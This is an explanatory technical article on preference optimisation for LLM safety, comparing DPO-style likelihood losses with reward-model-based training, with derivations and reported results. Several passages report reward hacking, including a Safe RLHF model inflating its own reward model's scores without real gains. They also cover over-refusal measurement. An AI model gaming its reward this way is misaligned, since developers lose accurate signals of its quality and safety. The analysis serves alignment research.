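# Token-level and reward-level objectives in preference optimisation: how each fails and which is more robust

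## Preference data and two ways of training on it

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the language model to favour answers like that one. Developers use these methods in the last stage of training to make models more helpful and get them to refuse harmful requests. One of the two dominant designs computes the training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) from the probabilities that the language model gives to the words of the two answers. The other uses a second network to score answers and takes its target from those scores. Researchers disagree about which design makes a model more reliably safe, and much of the disagreement stems from how a language model assigns a probability to an answer.

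### Tokens, answers and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.09. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, and a hundred tokens at 0.8 each give about two in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −22.3 for the hundred tokens). Even a good long answer is very improbable, because the model could have worded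 the same content in thousands of other ways.

Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning before using any comparisons. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, write this as minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The resulting model follows instructions, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model for measuring drift during later training. However, the fine-tuning data contains only examples to imitate, with no answers marked as bad.

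### Preference pairs

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's text messages without the partner finding out. One answer declines and suggests talking about the worry behind the question. The other recommends a tracking app and explains how to hide it. An annotator judging harmlessness picks the refusal. The prompt, the refusal (the chosen answer) and the instructions (the rejected answer) make one preference pair.

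For the dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 166,800 preference judgements. Language models wrote most of the 44,600 prompts, and Llama-family models wrote the answers. Human annotators and an AI system together labelled the answers for 19 categories of harm, including privacy violation, and three levels of severity. For part of the data, the annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the text-message example, those two judgements would probably favour different answers, because the user asked for the instructions. The meaning of "chosen" therefore depends on which quality the annotator was judging.

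A pair also expresses only a relative judgement. If both answers explain how to spy on the partner, the less competent one may still be the chosen answer. SafeDPO, a safety-training method that Cherednichenko and Klypa describe, uses separate safety labels to handle this. It swaps the two answers when only the chosen one is unsafe, and discards the pair when both are.

To learn from choices, a training method needs some link between a choice and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores:

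$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the refusal scores 1 higher than the spying instructions, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator picks the refusal. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so a reward of 2 does not mean "safe" on its own. The formula also assumes that people's preferences fit a single scale, with one number per answer, so it cannot represent a group of annotators who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

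### The KL-regularised goal

If the rewards were known, the obvious thing would be to train the policy to produce answers with high reward. In practice researchers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its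 starting point.

The penalty is there because the reward is an estimate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain that a learned reward may be high for poor answers once the policy writes text unlike the reward's training data, and that the penalty alone has not been enough to prevent this. They also give the exact solution to the problem, a policy with $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This policy can depend heavily on $\beta$. Suppose that the text-message question has only two possible answers, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the refusal has a reward 1 higher. With the same annotator preference throughout, the best policy refuses 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$, more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$, and about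 52% when $\beta = 10$.

### Two levels, and an overloaded word

The contrast between "token-level" and "reward-level" training comes from Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*.

A token-level objective is a loss computed from the log-probabilities the policy gives to the tokens of the answers in the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the standard example, DPO. DPO replaces the reward from a separate scoring network with an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is positive when training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model. The likelihood margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and DPO uses it in place of the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With $\beta = 0.1$,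 a margin of 1 in the text-message example means that the ratio of the refusal's probability to the instructions' probability is about 22,000 times its value under the reference model.

A reward-level objective takes its target from an explicit reward model, a separately trained network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. The score usually comes from a linear layer on top of a language model's final hidden state. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit the reward model to preference pairs and then use reinforcement learning to optimise for the KL-regularised goal.

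Yang and colleagues use a different reward-level loss, without reinforcement learning. They convert the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in a pair into a soft target. Where the dataset marks the refusal as chosen, the target might be 0.73. They then train the policy to bring its own preference probability for the pair closer to the target. That probability still comes from a quantity such as each answer's log-likelihood, so only the target is reward-level. Results for this loss do not necessarily carry over to RLHF, where the reward model scores new answers from the policy.

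Answers that a model generates during its own training are on-policy data. RLHF depends on them, while standard DPO uses a fixed dataset, which often contains answers written by other models. For example, a Qwen model trained on *PKU-SafeRLHF* learns from text generated by Llama models. The kind of data does not determine the level of the objective, however. Online DPO samples new answers and keeps the token-level loss, and the reward-level loss of Yang and colleagues uses fixed pairs. RLHF and DPO usually differ in both the source of the target and the source of the answers, so a difference in their results could come from either.

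"Token-level" has other meanings in the literature. Many papers reserve the term for methods that treat some tokens as more important than others. DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens with equal weight, whereas *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives each token its own weight, which changes during training. *TGDPO* (2025) uses a reward for each token to guide DPO. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to single next tokens, so that training compares the two answers at every step.

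By these standards, plain DPO is not token-level. Nguyen and colleagues call it "sequence-level", and so does *TD-DPO* (2026), because the token terms add up to one number per answer before they enter the loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes DPO as assigning reward to the whole response. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can be described either way. The original derivation treats the entire answer as a single choice, but the same loss also follows from a derivation in which the model makes one choice per token and every token has its own implicit reward. They also point out that in RLHF the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, while the reinforcement-learning algorithm optimises token by token. A reader used to this terminology could easily swap the two labels. In the sense that matters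 for the dispute about safety, an objective is token-level if it is computed from token likelihoods, whether or not it weights all tokens equally.

### What counts as safe, and who counts it

Semantic safety depends on whether an answer's content is harmful, however it is worded. An answer to the text-message question that opens with "I can't recommend this" but then explains the tracking app is harmful, while one that opens with "Sure" but then advises the user to ask the partner directly is harmless.

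Token-level and reward-level objectives are both only proxies for this property. A token-level loss acts on the probability of one particular refusal and one particular set of instructions. Each has thousands of paraphrases, whose probabilities change only as far as the network generalises. A reward model, which Yang and colleagues call a "semantically grounded proxy for safety", can in principle give all the paraphrases of an answer the same score. But it is still a proxy, because its score comes from a network fitted to a finite set of choices and can depend on surface features.

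Researchers therefore test the finished model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa measure it with harmless requests that contain alarming words (asking how to kill a frozen computer program would be one). The two figures need to be read together, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Many papers also report a win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer.

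Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so a judge model, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, usually does the counting. This reintroduces the problem with wording. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared one judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers. People labelled 314 of them safe, but the judge labelled 43 of those unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless remarks on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. The judge labelled only three answers safe that people had labelled unsafe.

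Judges do much worse on answers to adversarial prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, on answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack, and finds accuracy close to chance. The title probably overstates the problem for ordinary testing, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. Still, false alarms can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's precision. That attack samples many variations of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to err.

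The choice of judge also affects comparisons between training methods. Yang and colleagues used two judges on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without fine-tuning, one judge gave an attack success rate of 87.5% and the other 23.5%. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 93.5% and 81.5%. Fine-tuning therefore made the model less safe by both judges' ratings, but the attack success rate rose by only 6 points with the first judge and by 58 with the second. When judges differ this much, a gap of a few points between two methods means little, and comparing rates across papers that used different judges is unwise.

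### Where researchers disagree

*Direct Preference Optimization* argues for the token level on the grounds that RLHF is complex and often unstable, and that a policy can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues make the main argument for the reward level, which is that token likelihoods may not reflect what an answer means, whereas a reward model gives training a signal closer to meaning. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, hold that neither level is better in general, because the outcome depends on whether it is the reward model or the policy that cannot represent the right solution. The disagreement is over whether a falling loss means a safer model, which level follows meaning more closely, what happens when training goes on too long, and how well each level copes with adversarial prompts,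 wrong labels and unfamiliar requests.

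## The case for training on likelihoods directly

*Direct Preference Optimization* supports token-level training by showing algebraically that every policy corresponds to a reward function. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to preference pairs, without RLHF's separate reward model.

### From the KL-regularised goal to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, writing out the divergence in the KL-regularised goal and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the goal into a minimisation:

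$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The resulting values need not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution:

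$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL term matters. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

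This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens. RLHF gets around this by approaching $\pi^*$ through reinforcement learning. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

We can check this with the earlier example of two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 1 for the refusal and 0 for the spying instructions, $\log Z$ is 0.62 and the best policy refuses 73% of the time. The log-ratios are 0.38 for the refusal and −0.62 for the instructions. Adding $\log Z$ to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

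The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which therefore cancels. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the probability that an annotator makes this choice becomes

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

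Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given answer. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, which turns the expression inside $\sigma$ into the likelihood margin $m$. It then fits the policy to the annotators' choices by maximum likelihood. With the policy's two probabilities grouped together, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

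Developers train reward models with the same loss, except that a network's scores stand where DPO has the implicit rewards.

### What one update does

The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ raises the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

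The gradient on the right has one term that pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and another that pushes down that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both terms. It is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3, which the implicit reward orders wrongly, and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3, so training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet learned. Without this factor, the method can make the language model degenerate.

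Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ in the example of the refusal and the spying instructions. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0, the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. Suppose some updates then raise the refusal's log-probability by 2 and lower the instructions' log-probability by 3. The refusal is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the instructions are about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$ and the weight has dropped to 0.38. The loss would also be 0.474 if the log-probability had fallen by 2 for the refusal and by 7 for the instructions, which would be a case of likelihood displacement.

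Because the margin measures change since the reference model, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model already strongly favours the refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa consider this a flaw. In their method, Suan, the weight depends on how the current policy ranks the two answers, and a separate term keeps the policy near the reference model.

### What the view claims and what it assumes

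Proponents claim that one stage of supervised training can replace the RLHF pipeline. Standard RLHF uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them and adjusts the policy. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) points out that PPO needs a reward network and a value network, each of which may be as large as the policy, and that sampling slows every step. DPO needs only the policy, the frozen reference model and a fixed dataset, so developers have no reward model to train or keep up to date, and the policy cannot learn to exploit one.

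*Direct Preference Optimization* supports this with three experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled one, GPT-2 models completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier. Since both methods have the same optimum, the advantage must come from DPO being easier to optimise. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence because the only PPO model available did no better than the untrained base model, so the paper used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in. None of the three experiments measured whether models refuse harmful requests.

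The theoretical claim, that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, depends on several assumptions:

- Annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, or the Plackett-Luce model that extends it to rankings.
- The reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, and $\beta$ is positive.
- The policy can be any probability distribution over answers. A real network can represent only some of them, and Shi and colleagues build their objection on that gap.
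- The pairs are plentiful and varied enough to determine the preferences, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

Under these conditions the change of variables loses no generality. For any reward function, there is exactly one policy whose implicit reward equals that function up to a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the preferences nor the best policy.

The recipe also requires annotators to compare answers sampled from the reference model. Developers who reuse a public dataset usually break this requirement. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune on the chosen answers first, so that the reference model resembles whatever produced the data. Cherednichenko and Klypa call the remedy unconvincing, although they work on the same family of methods. They add that developers rarely train to convergence, so the shape of the gradient matters more in practice than the location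 of the optimum.

### Other losses on the same likelihoods

DPO applies the function $-\log \sigma$ to the likelihood margin. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form that allows any convex function in its place, and much of the later work consists of choosing a different one.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a fixed target for the margin. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts, Azar and colleagues proposed it because the fitted reward model in RLHF has a regularising effect, and DPO loses that effect along with the model. If every annotator picks the refusal, the Bradley-Terry formula implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin. IPO starts from another goal, which is to maximise the probability that annotators prefer the policy's answer to one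 from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. This goal does not require the Bradley-Terry model. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the quantity that IPO sets against the penalty has a ceiling, whereas *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that DPO's implicit reward has none and can overwhelm the KL term. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(u - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad u = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

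With $\tau = 0.1$, the target for $u$ is 5. The update described above raises one log-probability by 2 and lowers the other by 3, which brings $u$ exactly to the target and reduces the IPO loss from 25 to 0. If $u$ rose further to 8, the IPO loss would increase to 9, while the DPO loss would keep falling, to 0.371. IPO is therefore more resistant to over-training than DPO.

A fixed target can be too small when the reference model starts out badly wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the spying instructions a log-probability 8 higher than the refusal. IPO's loss reaches zero once training has narrowed that gap by 5, when the instructions are still about 20 times as likely as the refusal. This may help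 explain a result of Cherednichenko and Klypa, though their experiment did not isolate the cause. They trained models from eight families on *PKU-SafeRLHF* and found that IPO improved safety only marginally but caused little over-refusal, while DPO and SafeDPO improved safety greatly but caused more over-refusal.

SLiC-HF uses a hinge, a loss that is exactly zero once the chosen answer is far enough ahead:

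$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{sft}} \mid x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the required lead and $y_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is an answer from the fine-tuning data. The last term keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model without a second copy of the weights. The hinge compares log-probabilities directly rather than relative to a reference model. If the refusal has a log-probability of −40 and the instructions −38, the hinge term with $\delta = 1$ is 3. Once the log-probabilities reach −38 and −41 respectively, the hinge term is 0 and no longer pushes them apart.

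Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of supplying the pairs, again on Reddit summaries. The direct version used the human comparisons as they were. The sampling version drew eight summaries per post from the fine-tuned model and ranked them with a separately trained network. Judged by that same network, the direct version won 82.9% of comparisons with human-written summaries and the sampling version won up to 86.2%. But the direct version's summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, and training did not settle. The likelihood loss did well here without a reward model in the loss itself, but the researchers still used the ranking network to choose the checkpoint that scored 82.9%.

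### Adding safety labels

None of these losses distinguishes a harmful answer from a merely worse one. SafeDPO does this without training another model, by adding a yes-or-no safety label for each answer to the judgement of which answer is more helpful. Kim and colleagues begin with a strict version of the goal, which requires the policy to maximise helpfulness while giving unsafe answers zero probability. This is equivalent to setting the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity, provided that the reference model always gives some minimum probability to safe answers.

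SafeDPO's rule for swapping and discarding pairs follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Under the new reward, a safe answer beats an unsafe one with probability 1, whatever the annotator found more helpful. Two unsafe answers both have a target probability of zero, so their order is irrelevant. The loss also has an offset $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)$$

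with $m$ the likelihood margin after any swap and $h = 1$ for an unsafe answer. For a refusal paired with spying instructions, $\Delta = 10$ raises the initial gradient weight from 0.5 to more than 0.9999. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight does not return to 0.5 until the gap in log-ratios reaches 100.

Kim and colleagues prove that the offset leaves the optimum unchanged, because the ideal policy already gives unsafe answers zero probability. A real network never reaches exactly zero, so the offset does affect the trained model, and an offset of 50 made answers less helpful. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the same loss differently. They subtract a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of unsafe answers, and the offset then follows from the derivation. A very large $C$ would make training numerically unstable, but swapping and discarding pairs has the same effect on the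 preferences, so the loss can use a moderate value.

The experiments suggest that the labels do more than the offset. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and had a separate cost model classify its answers. The share of harmless answers was:

| Training method | Harmless answers |
|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 38.6% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels, without pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe | 50.5% |
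| DPO on harmlessness labels | 76.8% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels, with an offset of 10 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO, with an offset of 10 | 97.2% |

SafeDPO had a high share of harmless answers even with no offset. The DPO runs in the first three rows use the same loss, but their results differ by 38 points depending on what the labels measured and which pairs the data included. A poor safety result for DPO may therefore reflect helpfulness labels more than any defect of training on likelihoods.

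The main reward-level baseline in this study was Safe RLHF, which trains separate models of reward and harm and optimises against both with PPO. Human annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, against 93.2% for Safe RLHF, and found about half of each method's answers helpful. With 200 answers per method, these results don't show a clear difference between the two. They still support token-level objectives, because SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with a much simpler training procedure.

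The study also illustrates the risk that training will exploit a reward model. When Kim and colleagues scored the answers with models nearly identical to those Safe RLHF trains against, Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. This large advantage disappeared when independent evaluators scored the answers. Safe RLHF had learned to raise its own reward model's scores in ways that did not carry over to other evaluators, although human raters found its answers no less safe or helpful than SafeDPO's.

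### Weighting single tokens

All of these losses add up log-ratios with the same coefficient for every token. Critics find this crude because an answer's safety can depend on a few words. For example, an answer that opens with "I can't recommend this" and then explains the tracking app shares much of its text with a real refusal. Researchers who favour token-level objectives accept this criticism and treat tokens differently. This requires estimating which tokens matter, and that estimate is often a reward in another form.

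Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, make this explicit. They argue that equal weights would be right only if every token in an answer had the same expected reward, and they correct for the difference with importance sampling, a statistical technique that reweights data from one distribution to represent another. The weights come from two extra language models, one inclined towards preferred text ($\pi^+$) and one towards dispreferred text ($\pi^-$):

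$$w_t = k \cdot \exp\left(\mu \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, L,\, U\right)\right)$$

The log-ratio estimates the token's reward, and clamping it between $L$ and $U$ prevents extreme weights. $\mu$ is positive for chosen answers and negative for rejected ones. With $k = 1$ and $\mu = \pm 1$, a token four times as likely under $\pi^+$ as under $\pi^-$ has a weight of 4 in a chosen answer and 0.25 in a rejected one. Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways: by giving one model contrasting instructions, by fine-tuning separately on chosen and rejected answers, and by running DPO once with the normal labels and once with the labels swapped. The third method worked best, but it requires training two more models before the main run, which loses some of the simplicity that makes DPO appealing.

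In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen and colleagues object that TIS-DPO still fits one preference per pair of answers and only spreads it over the tokens. Their method, TBPO, applies a Bradley-Terry formula token by token. It compares, say, the twentieth token of the refusal, given the nineteen before it, with the twentieth token of the instructions, given theirs. In one variant, a token's score is the total reward to expect if the reference model continued the answer from there. Because the two tokens follow different texts, their normalising constants differ, so they don't cancel as they do in DPO and their ratio stays in the formula. TBPO estimates the constants with a small network on top of the language model's final hidden layer, much as an explicit reward model produces its score. A second variant avoids the extra network by scoring each token relative to the average at that point. Nguyen and colleagues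 report better and more varied answers than with DPO and earlier token-level methods. However, TBPO assumes a preference at every token, which is a strong assumption because annotators judged whole answers. Even a harmless phrase in the middle of the spying instructions counts as a loser at every position.

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, use no extra model. They keep the DPO loss and add a penalty on outlier tokens in the rejected answer. To find these tokens, they compute $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, each token's share of the implicit reward before scaling by $\beta$, and turn it into a non-negative risk score, for example by setting negative values to zero. They select tokens whose scores exceed a threshold, which is the median score plus $\kappa$ times the median distance from that median. Suppose five tokens have scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0. The median and the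 median distance are both 0.1, so with $\kappa = 3$ the threshold is 0.4 and only the last token is selected. The penalty is the average score of the selected tokens, multiplied by a coefficient that grows during training so that the model learns the broad preferences first.

Ji and Wan report that Llama-Guard, a model that judges safety, classified 86.8% of answers as safe. They also report a win rate of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, which is more than 10% above standard DPO, for about 5% more computing time. The method's risk score measures only how much more confident the policy has become in a token than the reference model was. A dangerous instruction therefore scores zero if the reference model already gave it a high probability and training has not changed that.

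*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses no estimate of reward. Its method is based on the observation that a few very common tokens make up most of both answers. In a standard preference dataset, 69 token types made up 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens that the two answers in a pair had in common. The method counts tokens in the first 4,000 training pairs, ignoring which answer annotators chose. It then gives a weight of zero to every type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total, and a weight of one to the rest. In one configuration this masked 50 types, such as "the", "of", commas and line breaks. The model still uses the masked tokens as context, but their log-ratios no longer enter the margin $m$. They therefore add no terms of their own to the gradient, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is computed only from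 the log-ratios of the remaining tokens.

To check that common tokens carry little information about preferences, Saini and colleagues had an existing reward model compare edited answers and measured how often it agreed with the human labels. Agreement was 67.8% for complete answers, 61.4% without the frequent tokens and 51.7%, close to chance, with only the frequent tokens. Deleting the same number of random tokens gave 56.7%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 52.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 49.7% with DPO. The method also scored higher than five others, four of which treat tokens individually. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it beat DPO by 1.3 points, and each score had an uncertainty of about 0.6.

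These benchmarks measure general quality, and a frequency mask could behave differently on safety data because refusals tend to repeat the same phrases. If half the answers in a dataset were refusals, all answers were 100 tokens long and each refusal contained "cannot" once, that word would make up 0.5% of all tokens. The mask would then remove one of the words that most clearly separate a refusal from compliance.

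## The case for an explicit reward model

Methods that weight individual tokens need to estimate which tokens matter, and several use an extra model to do so. Supporters of reward-level training prefer to have a separate model score the whole answer and to derive the training target from that score. Yang and colleagues favour this approach because token likelihoods may miss what an answer means. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, add that little in the preference pairs stops DPO from widening its margins without limit, whereas developers can regularise and examine a reward model.

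A reward model scores the complete answer, so it can give a low score to one that opens like a refusal and then explains the tracking app. Developers can check such scores and correct the reward model before using it to train a policy. They can also use it to score answers that no annotator has seen, so the preference pairs don't have to cover everything the policy might write.

### Building a reward model

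Developers fit a reward model, with parameters $\phi$, to preference pairs using the DPO loss with scores in place of implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the refusal 0.4 and the spying instructions 1.0. The gap is −0.6 and the loss is 1.04. If training changes the scores to 1.2 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.31. Training changes parameters that the network uses for every answer, so the scores of other refusals and other instructions change too.

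An explicit reward model takes a fair amount of data to train. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller ones on the comparisons it labelled. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same data instead of one did not help, but using four times as much data helped substantially.

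Even a well-trained reward model makes many mistakes. The reward models that *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained on helpfulness judgements ranked between 74% and 78% of test pairs correctly. Some of the errors probably come from inconsistent labels, since annotators agreed with one another on helpfulness only 69% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning on the scores

In RLHF, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the reward model's score for each answer that the policy samples:

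$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then makes answers with high penalised scores more likely. In REINFORCE, a simpler alternative to PPO, the gradient of the goal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\tilde r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline that reduces noise. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, sample two answers per prompt and use each one's score as the baseline for the other. If a refusal gets 1.5 and a set of spying instructions gets −0.5, the factors are +2 and −2. The update raises the log-probability of the refusal and lowers that of the instructions, as in DPO. But here the policy wrote both answers, and the size of the push depends on how far apart the scores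 are. Two equally good refusals produce no push at all.

The main safety advantage of an explicit reward model is that it can score new kinds of answers as the policy produces them. If the policy starts to present spying instructions as a scene in a novel, the reward model can penalise the new form immediately, provided it generalises to that form. A fixed dataset has no comparisons for answers that first appear after annotation.

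### A soft target for an offline loss

In the offline loss of Yang and colleagues, the soft target for a pair is

$$t = \sigma\big(\beta_r\,[R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l)]\big)$$

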